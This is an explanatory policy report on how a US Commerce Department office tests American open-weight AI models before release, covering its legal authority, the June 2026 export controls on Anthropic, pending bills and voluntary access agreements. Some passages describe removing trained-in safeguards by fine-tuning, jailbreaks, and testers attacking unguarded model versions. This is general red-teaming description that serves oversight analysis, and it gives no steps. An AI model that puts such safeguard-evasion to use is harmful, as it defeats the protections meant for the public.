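# Pre-release national-security testing of American open-weight AI models by CAISI

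## What open-weight release means and what CAISI is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce. It tests advanced AI models to find out how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it tests some American models before the public can use them. Most of the strongest American models run only on computers controlled by their developers or the developers' partners, and customers use them over the internet. Some American developers also publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. Developers can't take back files that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for others.

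### Weights, and two ways of releasing them

A large language model is a neural network, a program that converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer runs the network over an enormous quantity of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many repetitions, the network predicts well and has acquired abilities that nobody wrote into it as rules. Everything the model can do, from translating French to finding a flaw in software, depends on the values of its weights. The program that uses them is short and often already public.

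Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and specialised hardware, but the result is a file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, so users can send requests and receive text but cannot access the weights. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware, bought or rented, can then run the model without the developer seeing the requests or answers. "Open-source", in strict use, also requires the developer to share the code and information about the training data. "Open-weight" is the more useful term for security testing because the weights alone are enough to give someone else the model's abilities.

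The same company may publish a small model's weights and keep a larger model closed, or it may sell access to a model for some months and post the weights later. In the second case, the important date is the day it posts the weights, because until then it has the only copies.

### What a developer can still do after release

The developer of a closed model can still respond to dangers discovered after release. Suppose that a week after launch the model turns out to write working attack code for hospital systems. Because every user reaches the model through the same service, the developer can retrain it and replace it for everybody at once. It can also add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, search its logs for people who exploited the flaw and close their accounts, or, as a last resort, switch the model off. These remedies are imperfect because users keep finding jailbreaks,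 which are requests worded to get around the safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights would turn the closed model into something close to an open one.

A developer has almost no control over an open-weight model after releasing it. It can take down the download page, post a corrected version or tighten the licence, but the copies people have already made will keep working, even offline. The people most likely to misuse the model are also the least likely to install the corrected version. A licence that forbids misuse helps only if the developer can identify and sue the user.

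Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running the model on their own computer can leave these out. Others are trained into the weights. Late in training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can then train the model in the opposite direction, using examples in which it complies. This further training, known as fine-tuning, needs far less data and computing power than the original training because the model already has the abilities. It can also add skill in a specialised field that the developer left out.

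If a model does badly in a test before release, the developer can delay, retrain it without the troubling material, publish a weaker version, or keep it closed. After release, the result can only inform others. Software firms can repair the weaknesses that the model is good at finding, and buyers can avoid a model with poor security. Budd (2026), a US senator writing to two White House officials, praised CAISI's published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI has continued to test Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, though neither test could affect who held the weights.

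The sensible measure of an open model's risk is uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the new model than with the tools they already have. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back one more changes little, which weakens the case for closely testing every modest open model. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first open model to pass a dangerous level of ability, and nobody can tell which model that is without a test.

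### The office that does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which provides calibration services, reference materials and technical standards to industry. NIST does not license products, and developers work with CAISI voluntarily. What CAISI may do under its instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the White House is a separate legal question.

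CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the government announced it in November 2023 at an AI safety summit in Britain, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director the following February. The Institute tested models before release from early on, sometimes jointly with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" it, in NIST's word, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued the testing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down, so it doesn't show how many of the tests came before release or whether any involved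 an American open-weight model.

CAISI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities focus on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Cyber risk is the danger that a model helps someone find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, steal or cause damage. Biological risk is the danger that it helps someone make, obtain or spread a germ or toxin that harms people, animals or crops. Chemical risk is the danger that it helps someone make or use a poisonous substance as a weapon.

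The office's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (Friesen, 2024, *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer since revised). The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Elsewhere the phrase usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one, but in federal documents it now covers ordinary AI as well. NIST edited its general AI page the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). By 12 October the testing office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used that day in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand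 causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI". Because most of the record predates the change, this report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for the office under both names.

The office's official role has stayed much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a phrase NIST also used in May. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing foreign adversaries' systems, with attention to hidden backdoors. The list does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

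Its leadership has been much less steady. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. As of the November story, the head of NIST still held that position and there was no sign of a permanent director.

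The White House has reportedly become more involved with CAISI. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the AP article feared that political appointees might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and NIST's description of CAISI mentions no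 such arrangement.

In June 2026 Budd responded to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked the White House to let publication continue "to the extent possible". By November the Associated Press was describing the office as having stopped publishing its research. That slightly overstates the change, because NIST has posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the 9 June report that Budd cited. On 24 November it also issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Neither publication assesses an American model. If CAISI had tested an American open-weight model in the second half of 2026, the public might well not know, so the lack of a published result is weak evidence that no test took place.

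### Two aims in one plan

CAISI's present work is based on *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting, drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and is to oversee the plan's implementation (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, as Representative Jay Obernolte named them at a January 2026 hearing (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

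In its section on innovation, the plan commits the government to encouraging open-source and open-weight models but leaves the decision to publish weights with the developer. It argues that start-ups can build on such models without depending on a single supplier, that businesses and agencies with sensitive data can run them on their own machines, and that academic research needs them. It also gives a strategic reason, which is that models adopted around the world may become global standards, and the United States should want those models to be American. Competition from China has since made this concern more pressing. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

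In its section on international diplomacy and security, the plan gives CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) for national-security risks. CAISI is to work with the developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

These aims are compatible in principle. A government can promote open models and still examine each powerful one before release, as it does with new medicines. But the plan doesn't require or request that developers bring open-weight models to CAISI before publishing them, and it has no provision for what should happen if the results were alarming. The word "frontier" leaves another gap. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by some months, so a programme aimed at the most capable systems can miss them, even though an open model of late 2026 may be more dangerous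 than the frontier model of a year or two before. The treatment of open models came up again when the White House set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities under a June 2026 executive order, and they were exempted.

The same few people are also involved in both aims. Kratsios directs the office that oversees the plan, including its promotion of open models, and The Information reported that Lutnick had invited him and Cairncross in spring 2026 to help manage CAISI. That could make it easier to fit testing into an open release, but it could equally mean that the official who would have to ask a developer for a delay is also responsible for getting more American open models released.

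Whether testing reaches an American open-weight model in time therefore depends on four things: whether CAISI is allowed to test it, whether CAISI gets the weights before everyone else does, whether it can test them well given that other people will be free to retrain them, and whether any American developer has submitted such a model.

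## What CAISI is authorised to do

CAISI may test any American model that its developer agrees to hand over. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, CAISI may download and test it without asking, as anyone can. CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model before release, and no other federal agency clearly can either. CAISI's authority comes from statutes about its parent body, NIST, and from instructions that the Commerce Secretary and the White House have issued since June 2025.

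### What Congress gave NIST

The main provision is section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021, nearly three years before the government set up the testing office, so it gives powers to NIST and its director and doesn't mention CAISI. It requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI and to support a framework for reducing its risks. It allows the director, among other things, to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, support work on benchmarks and auditing methods, and sign cooperative research agreements and other contracts. In 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds.

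The statute only loosely covers CAISI's present work. Its security provisions mostly concern attacks on AI systems, such as inputs designed to make a model malfunction, while CAISI's national-security tests measure what an attacker could do with a model's help. The director can probably bring these tests under the statute's references to safety, or under a catch-all for any other area the director considers critical to trustworthy AI. But no clause specifically assigns NIST to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

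The section places no obligations on developers. Its standards and risk framework are voluntary, and the framework may not require anyone to use particular technology products. The section covers AI systems regardless of where they come from or how developers release them, and its only reference to openness concerns data licences. Section 18937 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code directs the NIST director to continue the same programme.

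### Instructions from the Secretary and the White House

The instructions that Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 explicitly include dangerous-capability testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks, one of which is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", which covers both open and closed American models. None of the six tasks places a duty on developers. Lutnick presented the change as a relief for them, arguing that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

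The instructions also direct CAISI to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and evaluations. This matters because CAISI's lead role covers only unclassified work, and some of the most useful tests of weapons knowledge are classified. By May 2026, NIST had reported that the access agreements also supported testing in classified environments.

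The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has even less legal force, because it is a statement of policy. Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policy documents, in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task under the plan as collaborating with "leading American AI developers". OpenAI and Anthropic both earn their revenue mainly from closed models, so the wording does little to include smaller open-weight developers.

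CAISI's instructions on foreign models are much more specific. Besides the search for backdoors, Lutnick asked CAISI to assess how widely people adopt foreign systems and how adversaries' systems might spread foreign influence. The Action Plan singles out adversaries' systems in critical infrastructure. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the plan also has CAISI join the Energy Department and the National Security Council in assessing foreign frontier projects.

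The mandate's greater detail on foreign models gives it no more legal force. CAISI cannot order a Chinese or an American company to submit a model. Foreign testing is easier because the leading Chinese models are often open-weight, so CAISI can download them, and it could do the same with an American open-weight model on the day of its release. If the office studies Chinese open models more closely than American ones, that reflects its priorities rather than its authority. Testing before release, however, depends entirely on the developer's consent.

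Because CAISI rests on executive action, a later commerce secretary could narrow its tasks or close it without asking Congress.

### Whether any law could compel a developer

In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined three possible compulsory powers and rejected all of them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, looked into the question in May, after The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a system that would give the government "first access" to new models.

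The most serious is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to let the government make private industry produce what the country needed in a defence emergency. Title I allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorises loans, guarantees and grants to encourage production of critical goods. Neither has much to do with inspecting a finished model. Title VII comes closer, because it lets the government collect information from companies, including by taking testimony and inspecting "books, records and properties". President Biden relied on the Act for the AI testing requirements in his 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded in 2025.

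Ball and Frazier regard Title VII as administrative powers. Its information-gathering provisions exist to find weak points in supply chains that the country would need in a war, and compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" with that purpose. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive. A government lawyer could argue that weights are a kind of record, and that frontier AI now belongs to the defence industrial base. The government would also find it easier to defend a demand for the results of a developer's own safety tests than a demand for the model itself.

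Even if that argument succeeded, Title VII, as Ball and Frazier describe it, would only let the government obtain information. It would not let the government delay a release while it studied that information, and for an open-weight model the delay matters at least as much as the access.

They briefly dismiss the other two candidates as stretched readings that courts would probably reject. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat control dealings in which foreigners have an interest. That power does not seem to cover ordering an American company to show its model to an American agency. The Communications Act of 1934 is the basic federal law on broadcasting and telephone networks, and an AI developer is neither a broadcaster nor a telephone company.

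Other writers have mostly accepted the legal conclusion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, agreed with Ball and Frazier and added that the government does not need coercive authority, because developers already submit models voluntarily. From a very different political position, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. The June order cites no statute for its review process, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

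Whether the missing law matters is disputed. Ball and Frazier think developers will cooperate to protect their reputations. No company wants to have skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, so developers may well agree to give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber risk, it could warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect computer networks. If a significant incident looked imminent, CISA's director could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments prepare. Such a warning would be even more useful before an open-weight release. But the reputational incentive is probably weaker for a small open-model company that the public has never heard of.

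Others think the government can already compel developers in practice, though the statutes don't give it that power. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026) says the order created a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) calls the August framework voluntary "in name only". The two organisations are on opposite sides of American politics, and both had in mind what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

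### The export controls of June 2026

Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them separately from CAISI, and they do not in themselves involve testing. They became the government's strongest power over AI models on 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the June order.

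Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5, its more capable model for cybersecurity work, with stronger safeguards. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026), Amazon reportedly told officials how a user could get around Fable's safeguards. BIS then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their country. Anthropic concluded that it could not enforce the ban user by user, so it switched both models off for everyone.

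By the end of June the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with officials on protocols and strengthen Fable's filters. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations, through Anthropic's cybersecurity coalition, Project Glasswing.

According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, BIS relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation that lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by a foreign military-intelligence body. The Commerce Department had not previously used that provision of the Act against a commercially available AI model. The June order gave the department only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted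 four days later, but the department acted before those tests could begin.

Legal scholars doubt that the rules stretch so far. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models themselves, although a foreign user of a hosted service receives only a model's answers. Professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested getting round this by treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop some other controlled item. The essay replies that the letter mentioned neither individual answers nor any such item, and that BIS has said that the possibility of access alone does not count as a release. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights stay on servers in the United States and only access to the models' abilities crosses the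 border. The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, so these objections remain unanswered.

The episode's implications for pre-release testing are less clear than critics have suggested. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and infers that companies which decline the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Londoño also reports Anthropic's claim that it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. If so, the government overrode its own earlier assurance because of a tip from another company, rather than punishing a refusal to cooperate. That may worry developers even more, and it gives them less reason to expect any certainty from submitting a model.

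The government also had tools other than export controls. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional. A developer that sells to the government or needs its goodwill can feel pressure even when no agency has legal power over its model. This applies equally to companies that publish open weights, and such pressure is the only form of compulsion in the record that could plausibly affect them.

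### Whether export rules can reach published weights

Publishing weights looks much more like an export than running a hosted service does, because people in other countries receive the model itself. But the export regulations exclude "published" technology, which section 734.7(a) defines, in essence, as technology made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination.

BIS applied that principle to AI in January 2025, when the Biden administration created a control on the weights of advanced models, numbered 4E091, that exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". BIS does not now enforce 4E091, so even closed weights need no licence under it.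 But the exclusion for published technology is part of the regulations' general scope, so it should apply equally to the provisions that BIS used against Anthropic. The French open-source consultancy inno³ also concludes that a genuinely published model is in principle outside the export regulations, and that openness therefore protects a developer from the kind of order Anthropic received.

The result is strange because the government can order a company to withdraw a model that the company could have repaired or switched off anyway, but has no comparable power over one that nobody can take back. No export rule can retrieve files that are already on thousands of computers. This explains why BIS should not try to control weights after publication, but not why the government should have no say the week before.

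The exclusion may not cover every open-weight model. Both the regulation and inno³'s reading of it depend on free and unrestricted access, and some developers ask people to accept licence terms or identify themselves before downloading. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats every well-known open-weight family, including Meta's Llama, as qualifying automatically, but whether a model qualifies may depend on its licence.

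A larger uncertainty is whether the exclusion covers weights that are still on a developer's servers, since they are not yet published. BIS could in theory send the developer a letter the day before release, requiring a licence to send the files abroad, and the developer could no longer rely on the objection that a hosted model never leaves the country. BIS also seems to regard licence-free publication as a policy it could change, since its January 2025 explanation claimed only that the benefits "currently" outweigh the risks. But a rule against publishing would invite a free-speech challenge and contradict the administration's policy of encouraging open models. BIS would also have to know that a dangerous release was coming, and without a test it probably wouldn't. Export law therefore offers at best an untried way to stop an open release at the last moment, and no way to require a test.

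### Bills that would change the position

Critics of the June episode who otherwise agree on little want Congress to replace improvised pressure with a statute. Londoño wants a law with clear criteria and limits on executive power, and the Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and a clear line of accountability. Several bills have tried to create such a statute.

Only one of the main proposals would make government testing compulsory before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, not at CAISI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer whose system crosses a set threshold of computing power would have to take part before putting the system on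 the market. The threshold depends on how much computation went into the model, not on how the developer distributes it, so the bill should cover large open-weight models. It would close the gap most directly, but it has made no visible progress.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that circulated in the House in the first half of 2026, would have established CAISI in law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft incorporated a long-standing bipartisan measure, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint a CAISI director to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems. That would have protected the office from abolition by a new secretary, but establishing an office in law does not by itself oblige anyone to give it a model. The draft's successor dropped the office.

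That successor is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. It grew out of "the broader Great American AI Act framework", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill never mentions CAISI and assigns the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for establishing the Under Secretary's office only through a single line in the definitions.

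The bill relies on disclosure and private auditors, and contains no government test before release. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess their risk controls at least every six months.

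The bill covers open weights more fully than any part of CAISI's current mandate does, although it does not treat them as a separate class. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers an open release. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could give CAISI early access without triggering the reporting duty. The bill also requires a new risk assessment for a substantial modification, and lists "releasing a model weight" as an example. A company that sold access to a model and later posted the weights would therefore have to publish a second report.

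The timing weakens this considerably. The report may appear on the same day as the weights, which leaves the government no time to react. For the largest companies, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but the weights would already be public. The computing threshold creates another gap, because the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computation, so a smaller company's open model could have worrying abilities and still fall below the threshold.

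Section 8, the strongest provision for an open model, would allow the Commerce Secretary to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This broadly means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence, would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. A private verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. If the weights were still private, the Secretary could stop the release. Violations could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and criminal penalties if wilful.

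After release, the same provision would have much less effect. Unless it stated otherwise, an order would cover copies that people had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models, and new models trained in large part on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded and retrained the weights would not be bound, even though the order covered their model. The drafters seem to have understood how open models spread and accepted that an order could not control every copy.

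The bill would also make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would bar a repeat of June if the government gave the same kind of reason, though Commerce might still try to justify an export order by pointing to foreign military use. The bill would also stop states from newly requiring developers to give outsiders access to models or weights for risk assessments. A smaller open-weight developer would then have to publish its own report but would face no federal or state test.

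None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. Rep. Lori Trahan was still pressing House leaders to act on AI on 16 September, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of these proposals will almost certainly have to start again.

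## How access agreements give CAISI a model before release

No statute requires developers to show CAISI an unreleased model, so CAISI relies on access agreements, under which companies voluntarily submit their models for testing. NIST has announced agreements with five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House's August framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so these agreements appear to be the only standing arrangement for federal testing of open-weight models before release.

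### Who has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024) announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. The memoranda provided for access to "major new models" before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, so a company that stopped sharing its models would probably not be breaking an enforceable promise.

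NIST presented the 2024 memoranda as building on President Biden's executive order on AI, and they continued after that order ended. In May 2026 NIST reported that CAISI and the companies had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Nobody has published the changes. The 2024 announcement covered safety "across a range of risk areas", while the 2026 one was almost entirely about national security, so the new texts may well be narrower.

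The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The announcement disappeared from the website within days. Gold reported in the CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the President planned to sign. The text survives in a bulletin NIST e-mailed to subscribers. The agreements seem to have continued, since Gold still described them as existing after the June order.

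On 24 June, Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement and that officials were pressing it to sign. A Meta spokesman replied that "we hope to sign the agreement soon". Meta became known for open-weight models through its Llama family, although Muse Spark, its latest model at the time, was closed.

Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open-weight models, do not appear to have announced signing an access agreement by early December 2026. Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* lists Reflection among the companies that the National Cyber Director's office briefed on the planned order, but a briefing does not commit a company to anything. Any of the four could have signed quietly, because the White House told CAISI to stop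 communicating with the public. But a company under public pressure to sign would have good reason to announce that it had.

Meta and Nvidia are among six companies that signed a separate accord with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is not a CAISI access agreement, and the auditors the companies hire are not government testers. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not one of the six.

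### One test, step by step

A test starts when a developer offers a model. NIST has never publicly defined a "major" new model, and it has published no way for CAISI to require access to a particular model. It has also not announced a minimum notice period. The period of up to 30 days in the June order applies to the separate White House review.

The company then arranges access, which has varied across the published cases. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used the time to learn how the system was built and attacked it after release, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute several early versions of its safeguards,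 which they tested on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

Neither company mentioned handing over weights, and the developer of a closed model has strong reasons to keep them on its own servers. A tester who works through those servers can send requests to the model but can retrain it only if the developer provides a way to do so. This limit matters far more when the weights are about to be released to the public.

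Next, the developer weakens or removes the safeguards. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" do this for CAISI. Otherwise the model would refuse harmful requests, and testers would not see what a determined attacker could eventually extract. Anthropic supplied a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected versions also let them measure the model's abilities and score harmful answers precisely.

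Experts from other agencies can join at this point through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. The taskforce covers cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. CAISI needs outside help because a measurement laboratory doesn't employ many people who can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work.

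It is unclear how well this cooperation worked in the summer of 2026. Gold reported that the White House had barred CAISI from communicating publicly and from attending interagency meetings. Some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing, while others argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

Finally, the testers report to the developer. In the 2025 work, they did this throughout the testing. Anthropic described daily communication during critical phases, and OpenAI held roughly weekly meetings with the British team. The developer decides what to change, and the testers can then test again.

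### The terms that remain private

Neither NIST nor any of the five companies appears to have published the text of an agreement, so outsiders know the terms only from press releases and what the companies have chosen to describe.

Confidentiality must be a large part of the access agreements. Anthropic gave government testers details of how its safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its policy prohibits, all of which would be useful to an attacker. The public doesn't know how long CAISI must keep such material secret, which other agencies may see it, or whether CAISI may warn third parties about a danger it finds.

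On classified work, NIST has disclosed only that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This could mean taking a model into a secure government facility, or letting cleared staff use classified questions on a system elsewhere. The difference could matter to a developer, because CAISI may not be able to fully explain a classified result to the people who have to fix the problem.

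Publication of CAISI's findings depends on the government as much as on the agreements. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the pause in CAISI's public reports would last while the administration carried out the June order, and that CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Developers can still publish findings in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in an AI policy newsletter, found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none or kept its findings private.

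### If the result is bad

Companies and federal officials have no legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer pointed out, and nothing in the public record requires anyone to act on a bad test result. NIST described the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and informing the government. It has not announced a passing score or any power to delay a release.

Some officials have considered much stronger controls. On 6 May 2026, the day after the announcement, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which future models would be released only once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, whereas CAISI can only tell a company what it found.

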